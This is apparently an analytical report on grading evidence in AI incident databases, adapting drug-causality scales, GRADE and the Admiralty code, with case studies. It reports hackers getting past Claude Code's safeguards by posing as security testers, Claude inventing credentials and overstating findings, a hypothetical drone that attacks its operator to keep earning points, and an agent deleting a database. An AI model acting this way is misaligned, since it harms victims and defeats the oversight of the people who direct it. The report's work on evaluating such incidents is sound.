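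Mouton and colleagues compared the Liverpool tool, a flowchart, with the WHO-UMC system on 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. For each case, two of their four raters used the flowchart and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories. The two raters chose the same category in 34 cases with the WHO-UMC system (kappa 0.61) and in 22 with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). The study was small, and the raters had more experience with overall judgement than with the flowchart, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that explicit steps produce more agreement than general guidance.

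Two steps in the flowchart caused much of the disagreement. Raters had to estimate how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event, and to decide whether objective evidence supported the proposed mechanism by which the drug had caused it. On the disease question, the odds of answering "low" were about five times as high for the clinicians as for the pharmacists. In about half of the assessments that got beyond the first question, the flowchart also bypassed relevant information, because raters never reached the questions on rechallenge and previous reactions. Raters' personal habits also contributed, with one favouring "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method they used.

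Even experts can agree barely more often than they would by chance. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts assessed 31 pairs of drugs and events. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.05 overall and 0.12 on whether something other than a drug might be responsible.

Practice on shared cases helps assessors agree. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) describes three experts who first applied the WHO-UMC categories to 46 drug assessments and missed their target kappa of at least 0.50. They discussed their differences, agreed on how to read the criteria, and then reached 0.641 on 42 new assessments and 0.762 on the 337 in the main study. The discussions made the experts more consistent, although people can also learn to make the same mistakes.

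High agreement can also result from missing information. Lopez and colleagues tested whether AI agents could help with the Naranjo scale by summarising the evidence for a human scorer. The final categories matched the reference assessments for 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. Agreement was perfect on five of the ten questions because the reports contained no relevant information, so every answer was 0.

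WHO-UMC acknowledges that nobody has shown any system to produce a "precise and reliable quantitative estimation" of how likely a connection is. It says a standard method can reduce disagreement and sort reports by likelihood, but can't prove that the drug caused the event, measure how much the drug contributed, or "distinguish valid from invalid cases". An assessor can therefore follow every rule and still give a false report a high rating.

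### From one case to several

UMC typically needs more than one report before it identifies a signal, meaning a possible new side effect that deserves attention. Its staff and outside clinical experts assess the reports individually, summarise them and search the scientific literature. UMC judges the reports as a whole using nine considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965.

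- *Strength:* the harm is much more common among exposed people than among others.
- *Consistency:* different observers find the link in different places and populations.
- *Specificity:* the exposure is tied to a particular harm.
- *Temporality:* the exposure comes before the harm.
- *Gradient:* more exposure brings more harm.
- *Plausibility:* there is a believable biological mechanism.
- *Coherence:* the link fits with what is otherwise known about the disease.
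- *Experiment:* removing the exposure reduces the harm.
- *Analogy:* similar exposures are known to cause similar harms.

Of Hill's considerations, only temporality is indispensable, since a cause can't come after its effect. The others make a causal explanation more or less convincing compared with the alternatives. Hill didn't intend them as a checklist with a pass mark, so an assessor has to weigh them together.

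A series of reports can provide evidence that no single report contains. If one patient's liver fails a month after they start a drug, it may be a coincidence. If doctors in six countries describe the same unusual pattern of liver damage after about a month, and several patients recover once they stop taking the drug, coincidence becomes a poor explanation. But the reports alone can't establish how strong the link is, because they don't show how many people took the drug without harm, or how often the same damage occurs in people who never took it. To measure the link, researchers need studies that compare people who took the drug with people who didn't.

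### GRADE and bodies of research

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely adopted method for rating a body of research, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a reassessment of Hill's considerations. Reviewers first combine the available studies into an estimate, such as the number of deaths a treatment prevents. They then rate their certainty in it as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while very low certainty means the true effect is probably quite different.

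In 2025 GRADE's developers published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven articles in the *BMJ*. Reviewers start with study design. Randomised trials begin at high certainty because chance decides who receives the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. All other studies begin at low certainty. If doctors choose who gets a drug, for example, the patients who receive it may be sicker or healthier than the rest, and statistical adjustment can't be relied on to remove every difference.

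Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

- *Risk of bias:* weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results.
- *Inconsistency:* the studies give clearly different results, and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness:* the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those that the reviewers care about.
- *Imprecision:* the range of plausible values is too wide to support the conclusion.
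- *Publication bias:* researchers or companies have probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have greatly overestimated how often the drugs succeeded.

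Under the rule for imprecision, the same data can receive different ratings depending on the claim being assessed. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The estimate from the trials is 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 6 to 52 fewer. The whole range supports the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths, so reviewers leave the rating alone. They lower it if the claim is that the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because part of the range is below 10.

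Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for studies without randomisation. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* gives three reasons for doing so in the conventional version of GRADE: the effect is large, it grows with the dose, or any remaining differences between the groups would have made it look smaller than it is. As an example of the third, if the sicker patients received the drug and still did better, the true benefit is probably greater than the estimate.

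Core GRADE keeps only the first two reasons for raising a rating. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering raising it by one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify one level. A dose-response pattern needs more caution. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common the more coffee people drank, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The third reason no longer raises a rating in Core GRADE, but reviewers needn't lower a rating for a bias that would have worked against the observed result.

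A case series describes people who received a treatment, with no untreated group for comparison. Guyatt and colleagues say that reviewers should "almost always" lower its certainty rating from low to very low, except when the harm hardly ever occurs without the treatment. For example, a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 1.64 cases of intestinal bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 within 30 days. These events are so rare in people who haven't had the procedure that the study provides high certainty without a comparison group.

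### What carries over to incident entries

An entry in an AI incident database resembles a case report, since it describes one suspected harm and has no comparison group. Applying GRADE directly would therefore rate nearly every entry "very low". The AIID entry on the lawyer's false citations from ChatGPT has much stronger evidence than the one on the surgical navigation system and the stroke, but both would receive the same grade. Both deserve that grade as evidence about how often such systems cause harm, but a user of the database also wants to know which of the two incidents happened as described.

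The colonoscopy exception helps identify the cause of a single incident, but not how often such incidents occur. Lawyers presumably seldom invented whole cases before chatbots existed, so a citation to an invented case points to a chatbot much as a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy points to the procedure. To estimate a rate, however, researchers would need to know how many court filings lawyers had prepared with ChatGPT, and the databases don't contain that number. Weak general evidence can still be worth acting on, and regulators have withdrawn drugs mainly because of case reports.

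Incident editors could adopt two practices from GRADE, though with different starting ratings. GRADE reviewers state exactly which claim they are rating, and they give a reason for every step up or down, so a reader who disagrees can see where.

The WHO-UMC categories fit more closely, because they concern single events and don't require a numerical probability. Timing and competing explanations matter as much for software as for drugs. The "conditional" category suits an entry for which more evidence is expected, for example from a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. If hospital records about the stroke might still become public, "conditional" would describe the causal claim better than a low grade, and editors could replace it when the records arrived.

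Dechallenge is less useful for AI incidents, because many are over in an instant. Switching off a surgical navigation system doesn't reverse a stroke, and stopping an agent doesn't restore the database it deleted. Medicine has similar trouble, and the raters in Mouton and colleagues' study didn't know how to proceed on the flowchart if the patient had died. Stopping the system is more informative when the harm continues or recurs, as when a faulty filter rejects applicants every day. Rechallenge could be easier with AI than with drugs, since engineers can often rerun a system without endangering anyone, though they may no longer have the same version.

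The most important difference between medical cases and AI incidents is how much is usually established before grading begins. When a doctor reports a rash, the patient and the rash are seldom in doubt, and a prescription usually shows which drug was involved, so the dispute is about the cause. In an AI incident, people may disagree about whether a video is fake, whether software made it or whether the event occurred at all. Murad and colleagues' questions on exposure and outcome come closest to covering these doubts, since they correspond to the claims that an AI system was involved and that harm of a stated extent resulted. However, none of the medical methods includes a separate rating for whether the event happened.

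Adding up points for incident entries would be a mistake for the same reason as averaging the four claims. The question about previous reports would cause a further problem, because Naranjo's version requires conclusive reports and incident databases consist largely of unverified ones. If editors gave a point for every similar entry, ten weak accusations against the same chatbot could raise one another's scores without anybody learning anything new.

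Any scale for incidents would also need a trial in which several people grade the same entries, discuss their differences and then grade a new set. They would probably disagree most about other possible causes, as the doctors and pharmacists did.

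## Source type and what each reporter could know

An editor has to decide how far to believe the people who reported an incident before weighing its possible causes. Source type, the kind of reporter or document a claim comes from, is a rough guide to the reporter's access (what they could observe or obtain) and interest (what they stand to gain if readers accept a particular version of events).

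A reporter may know enough to support one claim about an incident but not another. A hospital knows how badly a patient was hurt but may not know why the navigation software displayed what it did, while the software's manufacturer may know the cause but not the extent of the injury. A reporter's interests matter mainly for claims that serve them. A company that sells a programming agent benefits from saying that the customer misconfigured it, so readers should give that statement less weight. If the company admits that the agent ignored an instruction, the admission deserves more trust because it goes against the company's interests.

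| Source type | Access | Interest | Claims it can best establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official investigation | Investigators can often demand logs, inspect equipment and question witnesses | Usually small, unless the agency used the system or failed to supervise it | All four, once the investigation is complete |
| Court finding | The judge or jury sees evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge | Small | Whichever claims the court had to decide |
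| Complaint in a lawsuit | Plaintiffs know what happened to them but have rarely seen the system's records | Large, since they want money or a court order | The event and the harm, if documents support them |
| Company disclosure | The company holds the logs but may not see what happened to people outside | Large, since it wants to limit blame or promote a product | AI involvement, and events inside its own systems |
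| Journalism with its own sourcing | Reporters know what their interviewees and documents reveal | Little stake in who is at fault, but dramatic stories attract readers | The event and the harm, and AI involvement if they obtain records |
| User's post | Users see the screen and the consequences, but not the inside of the system | Varies from anger to a wish for attention | The event and the harm to that user |
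| Derivative rewrite | None of its own | Speed and readers | Nothing beyond what its source establishes |

The stage of an official process matters as much as its type. When the US road-safety regulator opened its investigation of Autopilot, it thought the crashes deserved scrutiny but had not yet established their cause. Court findings also vary in what they establish. A judge who sanctions a lawyer for invented citations may not need to decide which program produced them, because the lawyer is responsible either way. In the United States, a defendant who never responds to a lawsuit can lose by default, and the court then generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations without a trial.

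A complaint may also contain evidence that is stronger than its arguments. If a family sues over a chatbot's advice and attaches the full transcript, the transcript can support AI involvement much more strongly than the lawyers' description of the conversation. It may still not show what caused the harm.

Journalists are often least reliable when they report causes, because they seldom see the system itself. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, points out that news reports can give different accounts of the same evidence. For example, some reports on Amazon's hiring tool blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly presented such algorithms as better than human judgement.

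Users' posts can be better evidence than their low status suggests. The writer who lost the DataTalks.Club database could inspect the damage directly, and admits a share of the blame in the headline. Admitting a mistake is normally against a person's interest, although a dramatic account can also attract readers to a newsletter.

### The AIID's order of sources

The AIID has a ranking of its own, which editors use to choose the baseline report, the source that first establishes an entry. Atherton and McGregor give this order of preference:

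1. a primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, court filing, recall report, official investigation or company disclosure;
2. an independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable public address;
3. a specialised or local source with facts that are unavailable elsewhere;
4. a first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

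Editors should avoid rewrites that add no reporting and screenshots that nobody can trace to a source. If two sources are equally good and complete, editors choose the earliest one without a paywall. Free access helps readers check the entry, but it doesn't make an article more likely to be true.

The order works well for finding a document that fixes what happened and when, but it would work badly as a scale of evidence because its top rank includes a completed investigation, a plaintiff's untested complaint and a company's account of its own conduct. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consider each source's independence, closeness to the event and openness about where its information came from, so they aren't asking editors to treat these documents as equally believable. They also warn that an institution's own documents can be trustworthy about what it said and did but still "self-protective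 about responsibility". A carmaker's recall notice, for instance, is excellent evidence that the company recalled the car, but much weaker evidence for any claim in it that drivers caused the crashes. Journalists are more independent but may have partial access or rely on anonymous sources, so the strongest record often combines their reports with the institution's documents.

The database has depended heavily on the second rank. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined its sources in May 2024 and found that the *Guardian* had supplied the most reports, 143, followed by the *Verge* with 95 and the *New York Times* with 94. The eight most common sources, all large British or American news outlets, together supplied 632 reports, roughly a fifth of the total.

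### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence services also have to use reports from people with uneven access and mixed motives. NATO forces still use the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
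| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An analyst bases the letter largely on the source's record and the number on how well the information fits with what else is known, and is supposed to judge each independently. If an informant who is usually right passes on an implausible rumour, the report might get B5. If an unknown caller gives details that other sources then confirm, the report gets F1. A single ranking of sources would place the rumour above the caller's report. F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean that the analyst has too little to go on, like "unassessable" in the WHO-UMC system, and not that the source or information is the worst.

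The code needs two changes to suit incident entries. An editor would do better to rate a source separately for each claim, because a company can be reliable about its logs and unreliable about its own fault. The editor would also do better to base that rating on the source's access and interest rather than its record. A careful newspaper may have no way to learn why a model produced a particular answer, and most people who post about an incident have no record. The editor would then judge separately whether the information is credible.

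### A hard case: the November 2025 espionage report

Company disclosures are the hardest sources to rate because the reporter with the best access often has the most at stake. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. The AIID lists the event as Incident 1263, titled "Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code for Autonomous Cyber Espionage".

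Anthropic's full account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers.

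Anthropic could examine the accounts, the instructions and Claude's responses, which no outsider could do. But it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so it could not directly observe what the hackers did with other tools.

Anthropic had reasons both to play down the attack and to play it up. The account was embarrassing, since the hackers had got past the company's safeguards by pretending to be security testers. But it also advertised how capable Claude was, and Anthropic used it to recommend Claude for cyber defence. The account admits that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that didn't work. This admission deserves particular trust because Anthropic had little reason to make up something that weakens the story of a highly capable autonomous attacker.

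Anthropic corrected its web summary the day after publication. The summary had claimed "thousands of requests per second", but the true figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction shows that the company was willing to fix an error in public, but also that it had published the number without checking it adequately.

#### What outside researchers objected to

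Many researchers complained that they couldn't check the account because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let defenders recognise an attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made this complaint in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, adding that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack objected that the company had also given no hint of its evidence for blaming China. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up".

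Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether the story fitted an ordinary Chinese spying operation. She found it odd that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and suggested that they might have wanted to be seen.

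Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He based the link to China on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, breaks in activity on weekends and a Chinese holiday, and evidence he said he couldn't disclose. If Anthropic shared the indicators as he described, some outsiders could have tested parts of the account, but the public couldn't see their findings.

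Missing indicators are a poor reason to doubt that Claude was involved, because Anthropic would know its own accounts better than anyone. They justify more caution about the intrusions, which the victims' records could confirm, and about the extent of the harm. Anthropic could see data that passed through Claude, but it named none of the victims and was less well placed to know how much the theft harmed them.

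The figure of 80 to 90% is harder to assess. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about it at the time. Klein said that people built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Anthropic's figure covers only tactical work, so it can fairly leave the framework out. But it would also miss any tactical work done without Claude. If the hackers had done as much tactical work outside Claude as Anthropic could see, a share of 85% would fall to 42.5%. There is no evidence that they did, but Anthropic can't rule it out from Claude's logs alone.

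The sponsor's identity is separate from the four claims. An editor could be confident that somebody used Claude to break into several organisations but unsure who it was. The single "Reportedly" in the AIID's title applies to the state link, the use of Claude and the autonomy.

#### What came later

Several later documents made the report more prominent but added little evidence. US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director about the attack on 2 December 2025. They took their facts about it from Anthropic's report and asked which agencies had investigated and whether the hackers had targeted the US government. The letter shows that officials took the report seriously, but it isn't evidence that they had confirmed it.

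Two weeks later Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath at a congressional hearing. In the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he added that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and had shared indicators with other AI labs. He also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, which makes deliberate falsehood less likely, but Graham was still relying on Anthropic's own investigation. He also used the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic favours.

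The campaign now has a page in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods run by the non-profit MITRE. The page, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, attributes the campaign to "a likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. But a catalogue entry isn't a new observation of the attack. A victim's records, or the findings of an agency that had examined them, would be much stronger corroboration, and neither appears to be public.

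Some retellings also changed the facts. CyberScoop's opening sentence said Anthropic claimed that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few breaches. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* referred to "approximately 30 US targets", whereas Graham had described foreign governments and global companies. ComplexDiscovery described a November 2025 report from an unnamed developer and then wrote that Anthropic had "separately identified" an espionage campaign, apparently turning one case into two. Incident 1263 had 34 reports attached, but an editor who wanted to know what the logs contained would have to go back to Anthropic.

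In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on cases from December 2025 onwards. This time it included indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). The new report covers other operations, so it can't confirm the 2025 report. On the Admiralty code, it might improve Anthropic's letter for source reliability, but it would not change the number for the credibility of the earlier campaign.

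### Popularity and official status

The OECD's monitor (AIM) prefers popular outlets when it chooses the three articles behind each summary. It ranks outlets within their own countries, which the OECD says balances popularity against fair geographical representation. In an earlier version, Ledford reports, AIM simply took each headline and summary from the outlet with the highest rank on Alexa, a service that measured web traffic.

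Popularity is some evidence of reliability, since a large newsroom may have more people to check a story and more to lose from getting it wrong. But it doesn't show how much access an outlet had to a particular event. Suppose a local paper interviews the driver in a robotaxi crash and obtains the police report, and three national websites rewrite its article. AIM would rank the rewrites above the original, and its summary would then lack any detail they had dropped. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would be sources with better access.

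Preferring official documents creates a different problem by favouring the harms that officials investigate. A car crash may come with a police report and a regulator's inquiry, but there may be no investigation when a chatbot humiliates a teenager or a screening tool rejects a qualified applicant. If only official sources could earn the highest grade, harms that officials don't investigate could never reach it, however good the evidence. Agarwal and Nene note that incident databases lack mandatory disclosure and official validation, so that rule would affect a large share of entries.

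It is best to rank sources by their access to the facts and their interest in the account, regardless of status. A complete chat log from a user's account can then count for more than a regulator's notice that only repeats a complaint. The senators' letter about the espionage campaign would earn no credit for their office, because they had no access of their own to the facts. Official sources can also have a strong interest in the account. The Dutch tax authority, for example, had itself wrongly accused the families.

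This approach requires more judgement than a fixed order, and editors could misuse it by guessing at people's motives. They can limit this by recording only concrete interests, such as a pending lawsuit or a product for sale, and by stating which claim each interest favours. Official sources also keep some of their advantage under this approach. An investigator who can demand a company's logs will often learn more than a user who can't, so harms that nobody investigates will tend to receive lower grades even from a fair editor, and "unassessable" will often be the accurate label for them.

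## Independence and repeated reporting

A reader who treated each of the 34 reports on the Claude Code espionage campaign as a separate confirmation would count one company's account 34 times.

An origin is the person, document or log that a piece of information first came from. Reports are independent if their information comes from separate origins, so that an error in one need not appear in the other. Counting outlets doesn't show whether reports are independent, because rival newspapers on different continents can print the same press release. Reports in two newspapers with the same owner can still be independent if their reporters spoke to different witnesses.

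The same reports can be independent for one claim and dependent for another. Suppose a police officer and a passer-by both see a robotaxi hit a cyclist. Their accounts provide two origins for the collision and the injury. But if both know only from the company that the car was driving itself, their accounts provide one origin for AI involvement.

### How much another report adds

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a certain kind of report would appear in 50% of cases where the claim is true and 12.5% of cases where it is false, its likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 12.5, or 4.

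An editor updates a starting chance by converting it into odds, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio and converting the result back. A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the likelihood ratio is 4, one report raises the odds to 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 50%. A second independent report raises them to 4, or 80%, and a third to 16, or about 94%.

Multiplying this way is valid only if the reports are independent. A website that checks nothing will rewrite an existing article about as readily whether it is true or false. The rewrite therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and three rewrites leave the chance at 50%. An editor who mistook the original and its three rewrites for four independent reports would put the chance above 98%.

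The 20% and the ratio of 4 are only illustrations, but a ratio of 1 leaves any starting chance unchanged. If a newspaper normally telephones the people involved and drops stories that turn out to be false, its decision to publish a rewrite is a little extra evidence that the story is true, even if the article contains nothing new.

Many reports are partly dependent, as when two journalists interview the same witness. The second interview helps rule out a misquotation by the first journalist, but not a mistake by the witness. Suppose the witness would give the reported account 60% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Each journalist attributes the account to her 80% of the time if she gave it, and 5% of the time, in error, if she didn't.

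- If the claim is true, one journalist reports the account with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5.
- If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, so one article has a likelihood ratio of 4, as before.
- Both journalists report it with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.385 if the claim is true, and 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.066 if it is false. Together, the two articles have a ratio of about 5.8.

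The second article raises the chance from 50% to 59%, whereas an article with a separate origin would have raised it to 80%. However many journalists interview this witness, their articles can't raise the chance above 60%, because her own account has a likelihood ratio of only 6.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting chance | 0.25 | 20% |
| One report | 1 | 50% |
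| One report and three rewrites of it | 1 | 50% |
| Two journalists, same witness | 1.45 | 59% |
| Two independent reports | 4 | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 16 | 94% |

### Tracing a claim to its origin

To count a claim's origins, an editor can find the sentence in each report that supports the claim, note whom the writer credits, and then do the same with the credited source. The trail ends at somebody who observed the event, at a document or log, or at a writer who credits nobody.

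Writers don't always name their sources, but copying leaves signs. Two articles may cut a quotation at the same word, repeat the same unusual mistake or share whole sentences under different headlines. A note at the foot of the page may name a news agency. Coverage of a story about a US Air Force drone in 2023 shows most of these signs.

#### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's summit on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Two writers for the society, Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, summarised his talk in a blog post. In their account, Hamilton described training a drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator approving each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission,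 "it killed the operator". After the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send it orders.

By 1 June the news site Vice had published an article that relied on the society's blog post and podcast. That evening its editors put quotation marks around "killed" to show that nobody had died. Early on 2 June they added a denial from the Air Force, and a few hours later a correction from Hamilton. He told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

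By then the story had spread by several routes, including syndication, in which an agency lets other publishers reprint its articles. The Daily Caller News Foundation, an American newswire, offers its work free to any publisher with a large audience. Conservative Daily News and The Western Journal reprinted its article almost unchanged, under the titles *US Air Force Trained A Drone With AI To Kill Targets* (2023) and *Skynet*. Both copies end with the newswire's licensing note, so an editor could quickly identify them as reprints.

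The newswire later rewrote its article and put an editor's note about the denial at the top. The two copies appeared without the note. The Western Journal reported the denial, but in a separate article, *Air Force Colonel Denies AI Drone Killed Pilot*, which readers of its first article could easily have missed. The original source is therefore worth checking for corrections, even if none of the reports in an entry mentions one.

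Rewriting changed the facts as well as the wording. Das (2023) wrote in *Rogue Weapon* that the drone's moves would have killed the operator "had it been equipped with live ammunition". This new detail is probably a misunderstanding rather than a sign of a second source, since a simulated drone cannot carry live ammunition. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, presented the simulated death as real, although the article described a simulation.

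The denials also come from few sources. Vice and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) each quote a reply from the Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes what she told Fox News. Her wording is nearly identical each time, which suggests that she sent everyone the same prepared statement. If so, the three newsrooms that contacted the press office obtained one statement, even though their reports can look like three independent checks. Hamilton issued his own correction, but he also worked for the Air Force.

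On 2 June, the day the society published the correction, somebody posted an Instagram video that presented the simulation as real. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, traced the claim to the society's page about the summit and rated it false. Full Fact found the same page but concluded more cautiously that there was no evidence the incident happened as first described. It couldn't check which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, and it learned nothing about who outside the military had devised the thought experiment.

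The more cautious verdict fits the evidence better. The Air Force was in a position to know, but it also had an obvious interest in denying the story. Stefanek's suggestion that the remarks were "taken out of context" is not very convincing, because the society quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, accounts for that sentence better. However many times the claim was repeated, it had only one origin, and no support remained once Hamilton withdrew it.

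The story doesn't appear to have an entry in the AIID, AIM or AIAAIC. Schwartz and Lam (2023) list 18 new incidents in the AIID's *AI Incident Roundup* for May and June, and none concerns the drone. Four of the numbers between 533 and 554 are missing from the list, so the AIID could still have an entry for it. Even if the story had been true, it would have been a poor candidate for an incident, since a death in a simulation harms nobody. At most, the AIID could have listed it as an issue.

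#### Summaries written by software

AI-generated summaries make tracing harder because they often leave out who said what. On 5 June 2026, AIM added two entries about the V-BAT, a military drone made by the American company Shield AI. The OECD's *Romanian Naval Officer Severely Injured by Shield AI V-BAT Drone* (2026) describes an officer whose hand was caught in the propeller during an exercise off the Texas coast. The OECD's *Shield AI's V-BAT Drone Causes Injuries Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) covers injuries to American and Romanian personnel, the latest of them off the Texas coast. Both entries appear to cover the Romanian officer's injury, so anyone counting entries would count her injury twice.

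Both summaries also mention accusations that somebody concealed defects in the drone. The second attributes the accusations to whistleblowers, while the first uses only the word "alleged". Readers can't tell from either summary how many people made the accusations, or whether any of them had inspected the aircraft. They would have to open the articles and trace each accusation from there.

Databases can also make the opposite mistake of combining reports of different events in one entry. The OECD's *AI-Controlled Military Systems Cause Real-World Harm and Raise Ethical Concerns* (2024) combines articles about drone strikes, crashes of F-16 fighters, and AI-controlled jets in combat exercises. According to its machine-written explanation, the F-16 articles "do not confirm direct AI-caused harm". The articles cover different events within the same topic, so they can't corroborate one another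 even if their authors worked independently.

A database's summary of an incident can even end up being used as evidence for itself. If a journalist writes an article from the summary and an editor later adds the article to the entry, the entry gains a report but no new information. The same can happen with a chatbot's answer that relied on the entry. An editor who traces the claim back will find that it came from the database.

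### Duplicates and shared sources in the Agent Incident Registry

Dependence also distorts statistics that researchers calculate from many entries. Kumar and colleagues took the unusual step of measuring this effect when they compiled the Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of incidents with AI agents. They collected 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and the press. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, companies, dates and titles, and one curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, so without this step their count would have been 24% too high.

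Merging records of the same event stops it from being counted twice, but doesn't make the remaining records independent. The registry's main subset contains 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent. In 81 of them, or 24%, a real person or organisation suffered harm. The rest are mostly demonstrations and discoveries of weaknesses. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of 20 to 29%, the range of shares reasonably compatible with the data if each record were an independent random draw.

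Many of the records come from the same websites, so they aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, resampling whole websites instead of single records. They drew websites at random with replacement, took every record whose first source was on each chosen site, and recalculated the share of records with real harm. Repeating this 10,000 times widened the interval to 15 to 38%. A random sample of about 50 independent records would give an interval of roughly that width, so the 336 records contain much less information about the share than 336 independent records would.

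The team also removed the largest sources to see what would happen.

| Records included | Records with real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest website | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest websites | 67 of 166 | 40% |

The website that supplied the most records, an independent security research site, contributed 75, and none of them involved real harm. The top ten websites together supplied 170 records, just over half of the total, but only 14 cases of real harm. This is to be expected when people look for weaknesses and report them before anyone gets hurt. Each of their findings may be correct and concern a separate weakness, but the findings are still dependent because the same few people decided what to test and what to publish.

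The share of 40% lies above both intervals. Both were calculated correctly, but they show only how much the result might vary if the mix of sources stayed the same. If one prolific researcher had worked on something else, the registry would have contained fewer demonstrations and a larger share of real harm, even though AI agents would have been just as dangerous. Kumar and colleagues don't offer 40% as a corrected estimate, since the smaller websites aren't a random sample either. They also warn that the wider interval may still be too narrow, because a single research team or hacking campaign can appear on several sites.

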